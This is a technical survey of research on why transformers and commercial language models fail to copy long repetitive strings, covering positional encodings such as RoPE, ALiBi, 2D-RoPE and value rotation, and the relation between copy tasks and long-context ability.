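With a context of one token, the head can find the 8 in the payload and output its recorded predecessor, 1. With a context of two, it has to find 8 3. A token's vector can contain information only about itself and earlier tokens, so the 3 is the first position that can record the whole pair, and the answer is two places before it. In general, a context of m tokens requires each position to store those m tokens and the one before them. Ordinary text probably gives a model little training in this, because passages seldom recur backwards.

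### How much context a random string needs

Random bytes suit this method well. A context of m bytes has 256^m possible values, so a given context has about 65,535/256^m chance matches in a payload of 65,535 random bytes:

| Context | Chance matches per lookup | Ambiguous lookups in the whole string |
|---|---|---|
| 1 byte | 256 | nearly all |
| 2 bytes | 1 | about 41,000 |
| 3 bytes | 0.004 | about 256 |
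| 4 bytes | 0.000015 | about 1 |

A binary token carries one bit instead of eight, so a binary string of the same length needs a context eight times as long, or 32 tokens. Unequal frequencies lengthen the context further. If two randomly chosen tokens are equal with probability κ, a string of n tokens has about n²·κ^m ambiguous lookups. Setting this to 1 gives the context a model needs for a nearly unambiguous copy:

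| String | κ | Context needed |
|---|---|---|
| 65,535 random bytes | 1/256 | 4 |
| 3,000 random letters | 1/26 | 5 |
| 1,000 random binary tokens | 1/2 | 20 |
| 1,000 tokens, each a with probability 0.95 and b otherwise | 0.905 | about 140 |

In a string that repeats a short block, even a very long context can match in several places. If the repetition is exact and the context is long enough to show the position within the block, every match continues in the same way. The model can then still write the correct next symbol, but it cannot determine when to stop.

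A break in the pattern is harder. Take the block "a b" repeated five times, with the seventh symbol changed:

```
a b a b a b b b a b
```

After copying the first six symbols, the model has to write b. In the input, "a b" is followed twice by a and once by b. A head that spreads its attention evenly over these three matches would favour a and so remove the irregularity it was supposed to copy. Even the longer context "a b a b" has two matches, one followed by a and one by b.

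### Binary strings and sensor readings

Wen, Zhang and colleagues tested five leading commercial models on three kinds of repetitive string between 11 and 14 June 2026. They reported the results that July in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*.

The first kind starts from one random symbol. In each round, the experimenter writes the string so far, one new random symbol, and the string again:

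```
0
0 1 0
0 1 0 1 0 1 0
0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0
```

A string of 4,095 symbols takes eleven rounds, so only twelve random choices determine it. Its first 2,047 symbols repeat as its last 2,047. A model that relies on context would need to match more than 2,000 symbols to tell the middle of the string from the end. Wen and colleagues used lengths from 128 to 4,095, with 50 strings in each of five length ranges.

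The second kind consists of the letters a and b, with a appearing 95% of the time. In the third, which imitates a practical job, the model receives 200 to 500 simulated sensor readings, such as the positions of a pendulum, and has to rewrite them as a Python list. The readings repeat exactly every 2 to 10 values, so a model that simply continued the cycle would get every value right and could fail only by stopping at the wrong place.

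Every model became less accurate as the strings got longer, and exact-copy accuracy on the longer ones was often well below 50%. All the strings were well within the models' input limits. Wen and colleagues chose the symbols in the binary strings to suit each model, so tokenisation does not explain the failures on those strings. For example, where a tokeniser tended to merge neighbouring digits, they replaced 0 and 1 with "000" and "111" so that each symbol was one token.

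Another experiment varied the repetition directly while keeping the length at 1,000. Each string repeated a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 symbols, and its symbols were then flipped, each with a probability between 2% and 25%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all copied less accurately when fewer flips left more blocks intact.

Lack of storage can't explain this result, because the harder strings contain less information. With a block of four, a string carries about 145 bits at a flip rate of 2% and about 815 at 25%. A program could describe the 2% string briefly by giving the block and the positions of the 20 or so flips. But at each flip, many similar contexts suggest the opposite symbol. The score counts only exact copies, so it doesn't show whether the models missed flips or lost track of the length.

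### Random letters and long runs

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, published in October 2026, included random strings for comparison. They used lowercase letters at lengths of 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000, with 50 trials for each length and each of three conditions:

- In random strings, each letter is an independent draw from the alphabet.
- Moderately repeated strings consist of blocks of one letter, with an average block length of 101.
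- All-identical strings repeat a single letter throughout.

The two studies overlap in several models and settings. "Thinking" here means text that a model writes for itself before it answers:

| Model | Thinking in Wen and colleagues | Thinking in Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | not specified | none, and medium |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | low, and medium |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | off |
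| Claude Opus 4.7 | not specified | not tested |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | off | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | not tested | off |

Guo and colleagues found that these models copied random text "almost flawlessly" but often wrote too much or too little when the string contained long runs. Both papers report the commercial models' accuracies only in graphs.

The two papers seem to contradict each other because they describe results on different strings. In a string of 3,000 random letters, a context of five letters leaves only about one ambiguous lookup. Wen and colleagues gave the commercial models only strings in which short contexts recur constantly. In the random condition of the October study, the same models could copy thousands of letters exactly, so the failures in the July study are not due to a general inability to copy.

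The scores are for models available in mid-2026, and later models may do better. These models wrote out each copy directly. A model that can run a program could copy any of these strings with one command.

### Losing count

Qwen3.5 made three kinds of error on all-identical strings. It wrote 79,984 b's when asked for 300, stopped early on another string of 300 identical letters, and returned nothing on a third. Of its 112 empty answers, 69 came from the 250 all-identical strings, 43 from the 250 moderately repeated strings, and none from random strings.

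The longest answer, at 79,984 letters, probably ended only because it reached Guo and colleagues' limit of 20,000 output tokens. If Qwen3.5's tokenizer splits runs of b's into groups of four, as one of OpenAI's tokenizers does, that answer took 19,996 tokens.

Because of tokenisation, a model copying a long run of one letter has to count tokens rather than letters. OpenAI's tokeniser turns 300 b's into 75 copies of the token "bbbb", and 302 b's into the same 75 followed by "bb". The model has to reproduce the right number of "bbbb" tokens and any shorter token at the end. Miscounting by one "bbbb" makes the answer four letters too long or too short.

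Attention is poorly suited to this kind of counting, because the average of 75 identical vectors equals the average of 76. Differences in length can still slightly affect the result through the delimiters. If a head attends equally to one delimiter and 75 identical tokens, the delimiter gets 1.32% of the weight, and with 76 tokens it gets 1.30%. Otherwise, the model has to rely on its positional encoding.

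A moderately repeated string poses the same problem at the end of every run. Such a string of 3,000 letters has about 30 runs, so a model that had an independent 95% chance of getting each run's length right would copy only about 21% of these strings exactly.

Practice on repeated strings helps less than one might expect. Guo and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers on strings of up to 2,000 letters, nine-tenths of which were all-identical or made of blocks. Near the maximum training length, the version with rotary encodings had the following exact-copy accuracy under teacher forcing, averaged over three training runs:

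| Test strings | Exact-copy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 97% |
| Moderately repeated | 81% |
| All-identical | 26% |

The last figure varied widely between runs. Four other standard ways of encoding position did even worse on the all-identical strings. A modified network that encodes position in attention's output vectors copied all three kinds of string perfectly at about the same length, so a small transformer can do the task.

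### Context and position mixed together

Wen and colleagues suspected that language models combine content and position to find the next symbol. To test this, they trained small transformers to copy binary strings. Those trained on uniformly random strings of up to 100 symbols copied such strings perfectly but did poorly on strings with unequal proportions of 0 and 1. The proportions would not have affected a network that had learned to track position.

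They then trained a two-layer network on strings with unequal proportions and plotted its attention on a 100-symbol string that it copied wrongly. In the first layer, some attention went to the delimiters, which can indicate position, and some went to tokens a fixed distance back, which is how a head collects local context. In the last layer, the head attended to the correct source but also, at regular intervals, to wrong tokens close to it.

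This fits a mixture of the two methods, in which repeated passages disrupt the search by content. The paper did not examine attention inside the commercial models, so the explanation for those models rests only on their pattern of errors.

Fine-tuning did not remove the weakness either. Wen and colleagues pretrained language models of 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters with rotary encodings, then fine-tuned them to copy binary strings with unequal proportions of the two symbols. The models exactly copied at least 97% of such strings at about 1,000 symbols, but at most 25% of strings of the same length built by the doubling procedure.

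### Errors in reversing a list

Length affects accuracy even without deliberate repetition. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) measured how accuracy falls with length in several tasks, including a mirror copy, in which the model had to write a given list of digits in reverse, with each element on a numbered line. They tested three models released in 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) with thinking switched on, usually on 200 lists per length.

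Raju and Netrapalli found that the formula p^n, which assumes independent errors, fits the data poorly. They argue that errors are related because the model uses the same slightly wrong attention settings throughout the answer. Each step requires only a few tokens, but the model also gives a little attention to all the others, and these small amounts add up.

Their formula describes the largest error that arises in the model's internal vectors while it writes one answer. This error has q independent components, one for each direction that could lead to a wrong token. Each component follows a normal distribution whose spread grows in proportion to the list length c. The answer is correct if the total stays below a threshold τ:

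```
E_1, …, E_q     normal, mean 0, standard deviation σ·c
correct if      E_1² + … + E_q² < τ²
noise rate      r = q·σ²/τ²
accuracy        P(q/2, q/(2·r·c²))
```

P is the regularised incomplete gamma function, which gives the probability that a sum of squared normal variables stays below a limit. The product r·c² is the average squared error as a multiple of the squared threshold. It reaches 1 at a length of 1/√r, which serves as a rough measure of how long a list the model can handle:

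| Model | r | q | Length at which r·c² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.000267 | 4.2 | 61 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.000227 | 4.2 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.00005 | 1.8 | 141 |

Putting these fitted values into the formula gives the following accuracies. They are points on the fitted curves, not separate measurements:

| List length | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
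| 50 | 80% | 87% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 16% | 21% | 86% |
| 200 | 1% | 2% | 41% |

If errors were independent, a model that correctly reversed 80% of lists of 50 items would reverse 64% of lists of 100. The fitted curve for Flash drops to 16% at that length. The curve stays near 100% while the accumulated error is well below the threshold, then falls steeply as the error approaches it.

The formula fits all three models well, although it overestimates Flash on short lists. A good fit doesn't establish the cause, since Raju and Netrapalli did not measure errors inside the models. A version in which the spread grows with the square root of the length fits about as well, but they preferred proportional growth because it gives values of q that are easier to interpret. They also report no results for straight copying in the same format, so their results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from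 reversing the order.

Perceiver AR did far better on much longer mirror copies, but it was trained only on this task, with strings of a single length. The language models had to follow a written instruction for lists of any length.

Accumulated leakage could also explain the decline with length that Wen and colleagues observed, which they attribute to position rules that work only at familiar lengths. Repetition could make leakage worse, because errors from similar tokens tend to point in the same direction and add up instead of cancelling. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, and both could be right.

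Raju and Netrapalli tried one remedy on multiplication rather than list reversal. They had Flash treat each number as a polynomial, which labels each digit with its place, such as x³ for the thousands. The noise rate fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, which raises the length at which r·c² reaches 1 from about 7 digits to 16. With the labels, Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro without them. The labels distinguish otherwise identical digits, as a positional encoding does.

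## Positional encodings and copying beyond the training length

A transformer that kept track of position could copy any string, however repetitive. But to copy a string in order, it must look back farther when the string is longer, and common positional encodings make it easy to look back a fixed distance. A network may therefore learn a rule that works only at its training lengths.

Four options appear in most of the experiments:

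- An absolute encoding adds a code for each token's position to its vector, as in Perceiver AR.
- A rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so that position affects a score only through the distance between two tokens.
- ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the distance, at a different rate for each head.
- With no encoding (NoPE), the causal mask is the only source of information about order.

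Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that attention can, in principle, reconstruct positions and distances from the causal mask alone. For example, a head that attends evenly to t tokens gives the first one a weight of 1/t, which reveals t. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sequences of up to 64 tokens to output the token from two steps earlier, then tested them on longer sequences. Without a positional encoding, accuracy was 99.9% at 64 tokens, 83% at 128 and 30% at 512. The network had learned to look two tokens back, but its attention spread out as the sequences got longer.

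Wen and colleagues proved that a single layer with RoPE, ALiBi or no positional encoding can't copy every binary string of up to five symbols. The same holds for any shift-invariant encoding, in which only the distance between tokens matters. In such a layer, the query depends only on the latest token, which doesn't indicate the string's length. If that token is a 0, the head is biased toward the same distances whether the string has three symbols or five, although the symbol to copy is further back in the longer string.

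Two layers can solve the problem, with the first computing each token's distance from the delimiters and the second using that distance to find the source. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer RoPE network of fixed width can copy every binary string up to a maximum length, which grows almost quadratically with the permitted parameter size. The failures of deeper networks must therefore come at least partly from training. When Wen and colleagues gave a trained two-layer network a string longer than any in training, its attention to the delimiters became patchy, then broke down once the copy passed the longest training length.

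### Longer copies by content

A search by content doesn't depend on distance, so it can work the same way at every length if no symbol occurs twice. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) found in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* that transformers trained on short strings without repeated symbols can copy longer ones, but that repeated symbols prevent this. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave a theoretical reason in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They described a class of problems that transformers can solve, those with a program in a restricted language called C-RASP. Wen and colleagues note that copying with repeated symbols is provably hard to express in that language.

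A string without repeats can't be longer than its alphabet, so 26 letters allow at most 26 symbols. For longer strings, the network has to match several tokens at once. This can still work over a wide range of lengths if the symbols are random, as the copying experiment of Vasylenko and colleagues suggests. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of 32 to 64 symbols from a vocabulary of 32. These are the exact-copy accuracies with ordinary softmax attention:

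| Encoding | 64 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RoPE | 100% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ALiBi | 100% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 93.9% | 26.8% |
| ALiBi in half the heads, none in the others | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 96.1% | 85.5% |

The last row is a strong result because, if errors are independent, a network can make at most about one error in 26,000 symbols to copy 85.5% of strings of 4,096 symbols perfectly. However, each row shows the best of several training runs, and Vasylenko and colleagues chose the saved version of each network mainly by its performance at eight times the training length. The table therefore doesn't show how a typical run performs.

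The mixed encoding suits a search by content. The ALiBi heads can collect the last few tokens, while the heads without a positional encoding can find a match at any distance. With 32 equally likely symbols and a context of five tokens, there is about one ambiguous lookup for every two strings of 4,096 tokens. The network could therefore copy these strings without tracking its position, but the same method would fail on highly repetitive strings.

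### Sparse attention

Vasylenko and colleagues were mainly interested in a replacement for softmax, which always leaves some weight on irrelevant tokens. Their alternative, entmax, gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly 0. In the version they used, a token with score z gets the weight

max(0, z/2 − τ)²

where the threshold τ makes the weights add up to 1. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, entmax gives weights of 0.83, 0.17 and 0, while softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If 1,000 more tokens with a score of 0 join the input, the entmax weights stay the same, but the top softmax weight falls to 0.007.

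Sparsity did not help with straight copies. With ALiBi in every head, entmax copied only 14.6% of strings of 512 symbols, while softmax copied 98.8%. A version of entmax that learns to rescale its scores according to the input's length did about as well as softmax, with 86.6% at 4,096 symbols under the mixed encoding. It had learned to spread its attention more widely on longer inputs. The best result, 95.8%, came from softmax with scores multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length. This fits the softmax formula, since the score lead a token needs to get nearly all the weight also grows logarithmically.

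On mirror copies, sparse attention made a large difference. Vasylenko and colleagues used six layers for this task, again trained on at most 64 symbols:

| Attention, with the mixed encoding | 64 | 96 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 100% | 36.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Entmax with learned rescaling | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 96.4% | 56.7% |

With RoPE, every kind of attention that Vasylenko and colleagues tried failed completely at 96 symbols. They say that, to their knowledge, the eightfold extension is the largest reported for this task. That can be true only of transformers, because the Neural GPU reversed strings almost 100 times as long as those it was trained on.

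The paper gives the same scores (99.0%, 86.0%, 28.5% and 0.2%) for entmax without rescaling on straight and mirror copies, although the lengths differ, so one of the two rows is probably a mistake. The results with ALiBi alone support the same conclusions for both tasks.

### Rows and columns

Wen and colleagues changed the encoding so that the source is always at the same offset. Their method, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row and a column instead of a single position. A line break ends each row, and the column count then starts again from 0. With the payload 5 1 8 3, a start token and a token that introduces the copy, the text becomes a grid:

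```
column     0       1   2   3   4   5
row 0      start   5   1   8   3   line break
row 1      copy    5   1   8   3
```

Suppose the network has just written the 1 in row 1, column 2. The next symbol to copy, 8, is in row 0, column 3, one row up and one column to the right. This offset is the same for every token of the copy, whatever the payload's length. The distance along the text is 5 tokens here and would be greater for a longer payload.

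In each head, half of every query and key rotates according to the row and the other half according to the column. Attention scores can then depend on both the row and column differences between tokens, and a single layer is enough to copy binary strings. In the proof, all tokens have the same query and key, so the scores depend only on position. A fixed rotation of the query gives the highest score to the token at the correct offset, which receives more than half of the attention. The value vectors for 0 and 1 point in opposite directions and all others are zero, so the direction of the output identifies the symbol.

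Wen and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a one-layer network that minimises the loss on short strings, subject to a limit on the size of its parameters, will copy much longer ones. The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches this minimum.

Wen and colleagues trained networks to copy binary strings of 1 to 100 symbols, with varying proportions of 0 and 1, and averaged the results over eight runs. With 2D-RoPE, one-layer networks copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times the training length, or about 100,000 symbols, and twelve-layer networks at up to 100 times. Networks with RoPE, ALiBi or NoPE did not copy reliably beyond the training length at either depth.

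The shallow network's advantage may come from having no earlier layer in which to collect a context of several tokens, so it has to rely on position. A deeper network can learn a mixture of position and content that works on short strings. The tests used only ten strings per run in each length range, too few to detect rare errors.

### 2D-RoPE in language models

Wen and colleagues also built 2D-RoPE into the language models that they pretrained and then fine-tuned on binary copying. Pretraining used web text in sequences of 2,048 tokens, and fine-tuning used 200,000 examples with payloads of up to about 1,000 symbols. The exact-copy accuracies on strings with unequal proportions of the two symbols, as in fine-tuning, were:

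| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Encoding | 1,000 symbols | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 28 billion | RoPE | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.4 billion | 28 billion | both, in alternate layers | 100% | 73.6% | 3.6% | 0% |
| 1.4 billion | 28 billion | 2D-RoPE | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% |
| 730 million | 100 billion | RoPE | 99.6% | 29.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 730 million | 100 billion | 2D-RoPE | 100% | 96.3% | 72.8% | 15.8% |

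2D-RoPE clearly helped, but the models fell far short of the small networks' hundredfold extension. At twice the fine-tuning learning rate, the largest 2D-RoPE model copied 99.0% of the 8,000-symbol strings, and its average score on common-sense questions fell only from 46.8% to 45.9%. The same change lowered the corresponding RoPE model's score from 45.9% to 36.8%.

2D-RoPE seems to be only slightly worse than RoPE at ordinary language modelling. In the 730-million-parameter models with the longest pretraining, the loss on unseen web text was 2.388 with 2D-RoPE and 2.381 with RoPE.

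Wen and colleagues also tested these models on strings built by the doubling procedure, but their paper gives conflicting results. For the largest 2D-RoPE model at 1,000 symbols, the main text reports 100% accuracy and the appendix reports 66%. The sensor readings are better evidence that the method works on repetitive data. After fine-tuning on lists of 50 to 150 readings, the 350-million-parameter model with 2D-RoPE perfectly copied lists up to three times as long.

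2D-RoPE's advantage depends on line breaks. When Wen and colleagues replaced the line break before the copy with an asterisk, 2D-RoPE lost most or all of its advantage at longer lengths, because the whole text then formed a single row. A payload that contains line breaks, such as a computer program, poses a different problem, because each source token is then several rows above its copy, and how many rows depends on how many lines the payload has. The binary copying task doesn't test this, since each payload is a single line.

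Another version, Auto-2D-RoPE, learns where rows begin. In each layer, it computes two numbers from every token, which determine how the coordinates change. It can learn to move to the next column after most tokens and to start a new row after a separator. It still copied longer strings when the separator was an asterisk.

### Offsets as remainders

Guo and colleagues looked for an encoding that would also help the network recognize when to stop. RoPE and ALiBi change only the attention weights, so they help little with counting identical letters, which all have the same value vector.

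Their solution is to rotate the values instead. The operation, which Jianlin Su described in 2025, turns each value backwards according to its own position and turns the result forwards according to the position of the query:

```
output(t) = turn(t) · Σ_j w(t, j) · turn(−j) · v(j)
```

Here turn(j) rotates a pair of numbers by j × 360°/q, where q is the head's period. If the head puts all its weight on a delimiter at position j, the two rotations combine into a single rotation by (t − j) × 360°/q. The output's angle then gives the remainder when t − j is divided by q.

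Guo and colleagues give each head a different prime number as its period. A payload symbol's offset is its distance from the start token, and a copied symbol's offset is its distance from the delimiter that introduces the copy. The third payload symbol and its copy therefore both have offset 3.

Take two heads with periods 5 and 7, and suppose the network has just written the second symbol. Its offset leaves the remainders 2 and 2. Turning each by one more step gives 3 and 3, and the second layer searches the payload for that pair. The score of each candidate is the sum of cos(360° × difference/q) − 1 over the two periods, where the difference is between its offset and 3:

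| Offset | Remainder with 5 | Remainder with 7 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | −1.07 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | −1.22 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | −1.81 |
| 38 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Only offset 3 gets the maximum score of 0 until offset 38, because the pairs of remainders repeat every 5 × 7 = 35 steps. With the eight primes from 2 to 19, the remainders repeat only every 9,699,690 steps, the product of those primes.

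The network also uses this search to stop copying. For a payload of n symbols, the closing delimiter has offset n + 1, so the network finds it after copying the last symbol and outputs the end marker. Each lookup moves one place forward, like the NTM's shift, but the network counts from a delimiter rather than from the previous read.

Guo and colleagues proved that, for any sufficiently large N, a two-layer network of this kind can copy every string of up to N symbols and stop correctly. The required width grows more slowly than the logarithm of N.

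### Why some transformers cannot stop

Guo and colleagues also proved that certain other transformers must fail on long runs of one symbol. These transformers use position only through a term added to the attention scores, and that term stays constant beyond some distance. The proof covers transformers with no positional encoding, but not those with RoPE. It also covers a version of ALiBi that builds up its penalty step by step and rounds it each time, because rounding eventually stops the penalty from growing.

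The proof assumes that the computer adds the softmax terms one at a time, from left to right, and rounds after each addition. Repeatedly adding the same number then eventually stops changing the total. In arithmetic with three significant digits, for example, a count that goes up by ones gets stuck at 1,000, because 1,001 rounds back to 1,000. With p-bit numbers, this happens after at most 2^p additions.

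Consider a long run of b's. In the first layer they all have the same key and value, so once the totals stop changing, every further b gets the same output as the one before it. The second layer therefore receives identical vectors from that point on, and the argument repeats. After the last layer, an extra b makes no difference to the prediction if the run is already longer than

threshold = sum over all layers of (2^p + distance at which the added term becomes constant)

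When the network copies a string of b's longer than this threshold, it has to predict b for the last symbol and then the end marker. But its prediction doesn't change after the last b, so it writes another b instead. Unless it made a mistake earlier, it continues to write b's until its context is full.

Higher precision raises the threshold, but making the network wider does not. For 12 layers without a positional encoding, the threshold is 3,072 symbols with 8-bit numbers and 786,432 with 16-bit numbers. Failure is certain only at the threshold, and a network may fail well before it. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the argument holds for other ways of adding up the terms. The argument also doesn't directly explain the overruns of commercial models, most of which use RoPE.

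### Training on repeated letters

The small transformer that copied all three kinds of string perfectly in the training experiment of Guo and colleagues used value rotation. It had two layers, a width of 256 and four heads, with periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13, while the six-layer networks with other encodings had a width of 512. The full set of exact-copy accuracies near the maximum training length of 2,000 letters, averaged over three runs, was:

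| Encoding | Random | Moderately repeated | All-identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0% | 4.9% |
| Absolute | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| RoPE | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Value rotation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Hard-ALiBi, half of the heads attend only to the last one to four tokens, and the others have no positional encoding. It copied random strings perfectly, since a short context is enough for them, but did poorly on both kinds of repetitive string. The network without positional encoding used 16-bit numbers, so the proof guarantees failure only on runs of more than 393,216 letters. Its errors at 2,000 letters must have another cause or come from a much earlier loss of precision.

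The networks with value rotation also trained for longer than any of the others, because Guo and colleagues stopped each kind according to its progress. The extra training is unlikely to explain the difference, however. When they moved the same rotations from the values to the queries and keys, changed nothing else in the design, and trained for even longer, all three runs scored 0% at 2,000 letters on every kind of string. On the all-identical strings, these networks predicted every letter correctly but never the end marker.

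Value rotation still worked on strings much longer than those in training. Between 2,008 and 5,000 letters, average accuracy was 98.0% on random strings, 99.6% on moderately repeated ones and 99.8% on all-identical ones. At 5,008 letters, accuracy fell to 0.35% on random strings and 25% on moderately repeated ones.

The drop comes just after 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005, where the remainders begin to repeat. In a string of 5,008 letters, the last three have the same remainders as the first three, and the delimiter at the end has the same remainders as the fourth letter. A network that relies on remainders can't distinguish the positions in each matching pair. When all the letters are identical, confusing two of them does no harm, but confusing a letter with the delimiter can end the copy too early or too late. Accuracy on these strings at 5,008 letters was 73%, 91% and 3% in the three runs.

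This is unusually direct evidence of how a trained network copies, because four numbers that Guo and colleagues chose before training determine the length at which it fails. Adding a head with period 17 would in theory extend the range to 85,085, but they did not test this.

No published work tests either method in a full-scale language model. Guo and colleagues trained models with value rotation only on copying, and they leave open how well it works with RoPE and whether it harms tasks that depend on the content of the values. 2D-RoPE has been used in pretraining, but only with up to 1.4 billion parameters and 2,048-token sequences, and Wen and colleagues leave scaling Auto-2D-RoPE to future work. Vasylenko and colleagues trained language models of 420 million parameters with their mixed encoding, but tested them on text prediction, question answering and retrieval, not on copying.

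## Does copying predict the use of long inputs?

Value rotation and 2D-RoPE improve copying, but copying random strings has little practical use in itself. Researchers use copy tasks because they expect the scores to indicate how well a network will handle other long inputs.

Copying is a good place to start because each copy has exactly one correct answer, its source lies at a known distance, and the network can't have encountered it in training. By contrast, a model that answers questions about a famous novel may have learned the answers in pretraining.

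Copying uses only one operation, fetching a symbol from a predictable place. Every payload symbol matters equally, so the task doesn't test whether a network can select what to keep. Most of the networks in this literature were also trained only on copying, so their scores don't show what the same designs learn from ordinary text. Perceiver AR offers a direct check, because Hawthorne and colleagues also trained it on books and images.

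### Perceiver AR on books and images

The first set of books, PG-19, contains English-language books published before 1919. Hawthorne and colleagues measured perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits. A perplexity of 16 is equivalent to choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Perceiver AR reached 28.9 on the test books with a context of 2,048 tokens and 29.0 with 4,096. Both results beat the earlier records cited in the paper, but the longer context did not help. The two networks also differed in dropout rate, the share of connections randomly disabled during training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of context length.

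PG-19 has few test books, so Hawthorne and colleagues repeated the experiment on an internal collection of 4 million books:

| Context in tokens | Perplexity | Loss in bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 14.88 | 3.895 |
| 4,096 | 14.60 | 3.868 |
| 8,192 | 14.57 | 3.865 |
| 16,384 | 14.56 | 3.864 |

A context 16 times as long lowered the loss by 0.03 bits per token, and almost nine-tenths of that reduction came from the first 4,096 tokens. In a related comparison on test books, extra layers helped more than a longer context. Five more layers lowered Transformer-XL's loss by 0.054 bits, while the longer context lowered Perceiver AR's by 0.027. A longer context can also leave less memory for layers. When Hawthorne and colleagues trained the deepest networks that fit in memory, the one with 16,384 tokens had 56 layers and a perplexity of 12.82, while the one with 8,192 tokens had 60 layers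 and a better perplexity of 12.66.

The image experiment used pictures of 64 × 64 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, or 12,288 values in all. Hawthorne and colleagues trained the network on them in two orders. The standard order gives all three colours of one pixel before the next pixel. The other gives all the red values first, then all the green, then all the blue. The figures are losses in bits per value:

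| Context in tokens | Standard order | Colour by colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3.55 | 4.63 |
| 12,289 | 3.54 | 3.53 |

In the standard order, the last 1,024 tokens cover about five rows of the picture in all three colours, which is evidently enough. In the other order, a pixel's green value comes exactly 4,096 tokens after its red value, and its blue value comes 4,096 tokens after that. Both distances are longer than the short context. A pixel's three colour values are usually close to each other, so losing access to the earlier ones adds 1.10 bits per value.

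A long context therefore helps when distant tokens contain information that nearby ones don't. The copy task is the extreme case, since the source is the only useful token and finding it saves nearly 8 bits per byte. The reordered images resemble a copy task because the source is always in a predictable place. Each token carries codes for its row, column and colour, so the network can find the source by matching the row and column in another colour.

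In books, unlike in the copy task, recent text already contains most of what helps to predict the next word, and a useful earlier passage could be anywhere. Perceiver AR may also be badly suited to finding such passages, because its cross-attention can't search for a phrase.

Although the average gain is small, a few tokens could still benefit greatly, such as a name that last appeared several chapters earlier. If the entire gain on the 4 million books came from 1% of the tokens, it would be about 3 bits for each of those tokens.

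### Perceiver AR at equal compute

Yu, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *MEGABYTE*, compared Perceiver AR with an ordinary transformer and with their own design on the same computing budget. Their network, MEGABYTE, divides the input into patches of, for example, eight bytes. A large transformer reads one vector per patch, and a small one predicts the bytes within each patch. The transformer had a context of 1,024 bytes and the other two had 8,192. All three trained on 80 billion bytes of each kind of text, with these losses in bits per byte:

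| Text | Average document in bytes | Transformer | Perceiver AR | MEGABYTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG-19 | 411,404 | 1.057 | 1.104 | 1.000 |
| Stories | 35,265 | 1.064 | 1.070 | 0.978 |
| Books | 509,526 | 1.097 | 1.104 | 1.007 |
| Scientific papers | 58,518 | 0.816 | 0.791 | 0.678 |
| Computer code | 7,461 | 0.575 | 0.546 | 0.411 |

With a context eight times as long as the transformer's, Perceiver AR did better on papers and code but worse on all three kinds of prose. Exact repetition is a more likely reason for the difference than document length, which can't explain it because the books are the longest documents and the code files are the shortest. Programs reuse variable names and the papers reuse formatting commands, so looking up an earlier string often gives the next bytes. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

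The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context, because the models also differ in size. Perceiver AR had 248 million parameters, the transformer had 320 million, and MEGABYTE had about a billion, which was practical because its large transformer runs only once per patch. But MEGABYTE's predictions on PG-19 improved throughout its 8,192-byte window, so text that far back does help. At roughly four bytes per token, the window covers about 2,000 tokens, which is also the length beyond which Hawthorne and colleagues saw no further gains on PG-19.

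Perceiver AR beat the transformer in every image and audio comparison, with the largest gap on large images. At 640 × 640 pixels, the transformer's loss was 2.847 bits per byte, Perceiver AR's was 2.345 and MEGABYTE's was 2.282. Perceiver AR's ability to reach distant tokens was thus useful for some kinds of data, but its copy score did not predict which kinds.

### Finding one item

Most tests of long-context language models require the model to retrieve one item instead of reproducing the whole input. In a passkey test, a short random number is hidden in long filler text, and the model must report it at the end. A five-digit passkey carries 16.6 bits, while Perceiver AR's mirrored string carried about 31,600 times as much.

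The needle-in-a-haystack test works the same way but uses a fact, which the experimenter hides at different depths in the text. According to the *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), most current models score above 98%, so the test barely distinguishes them. *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (Subquadratic, June 2026) reported nearly perfect scores at 12 million tokens for a model trained mostly on inputs of 1 million tokens.

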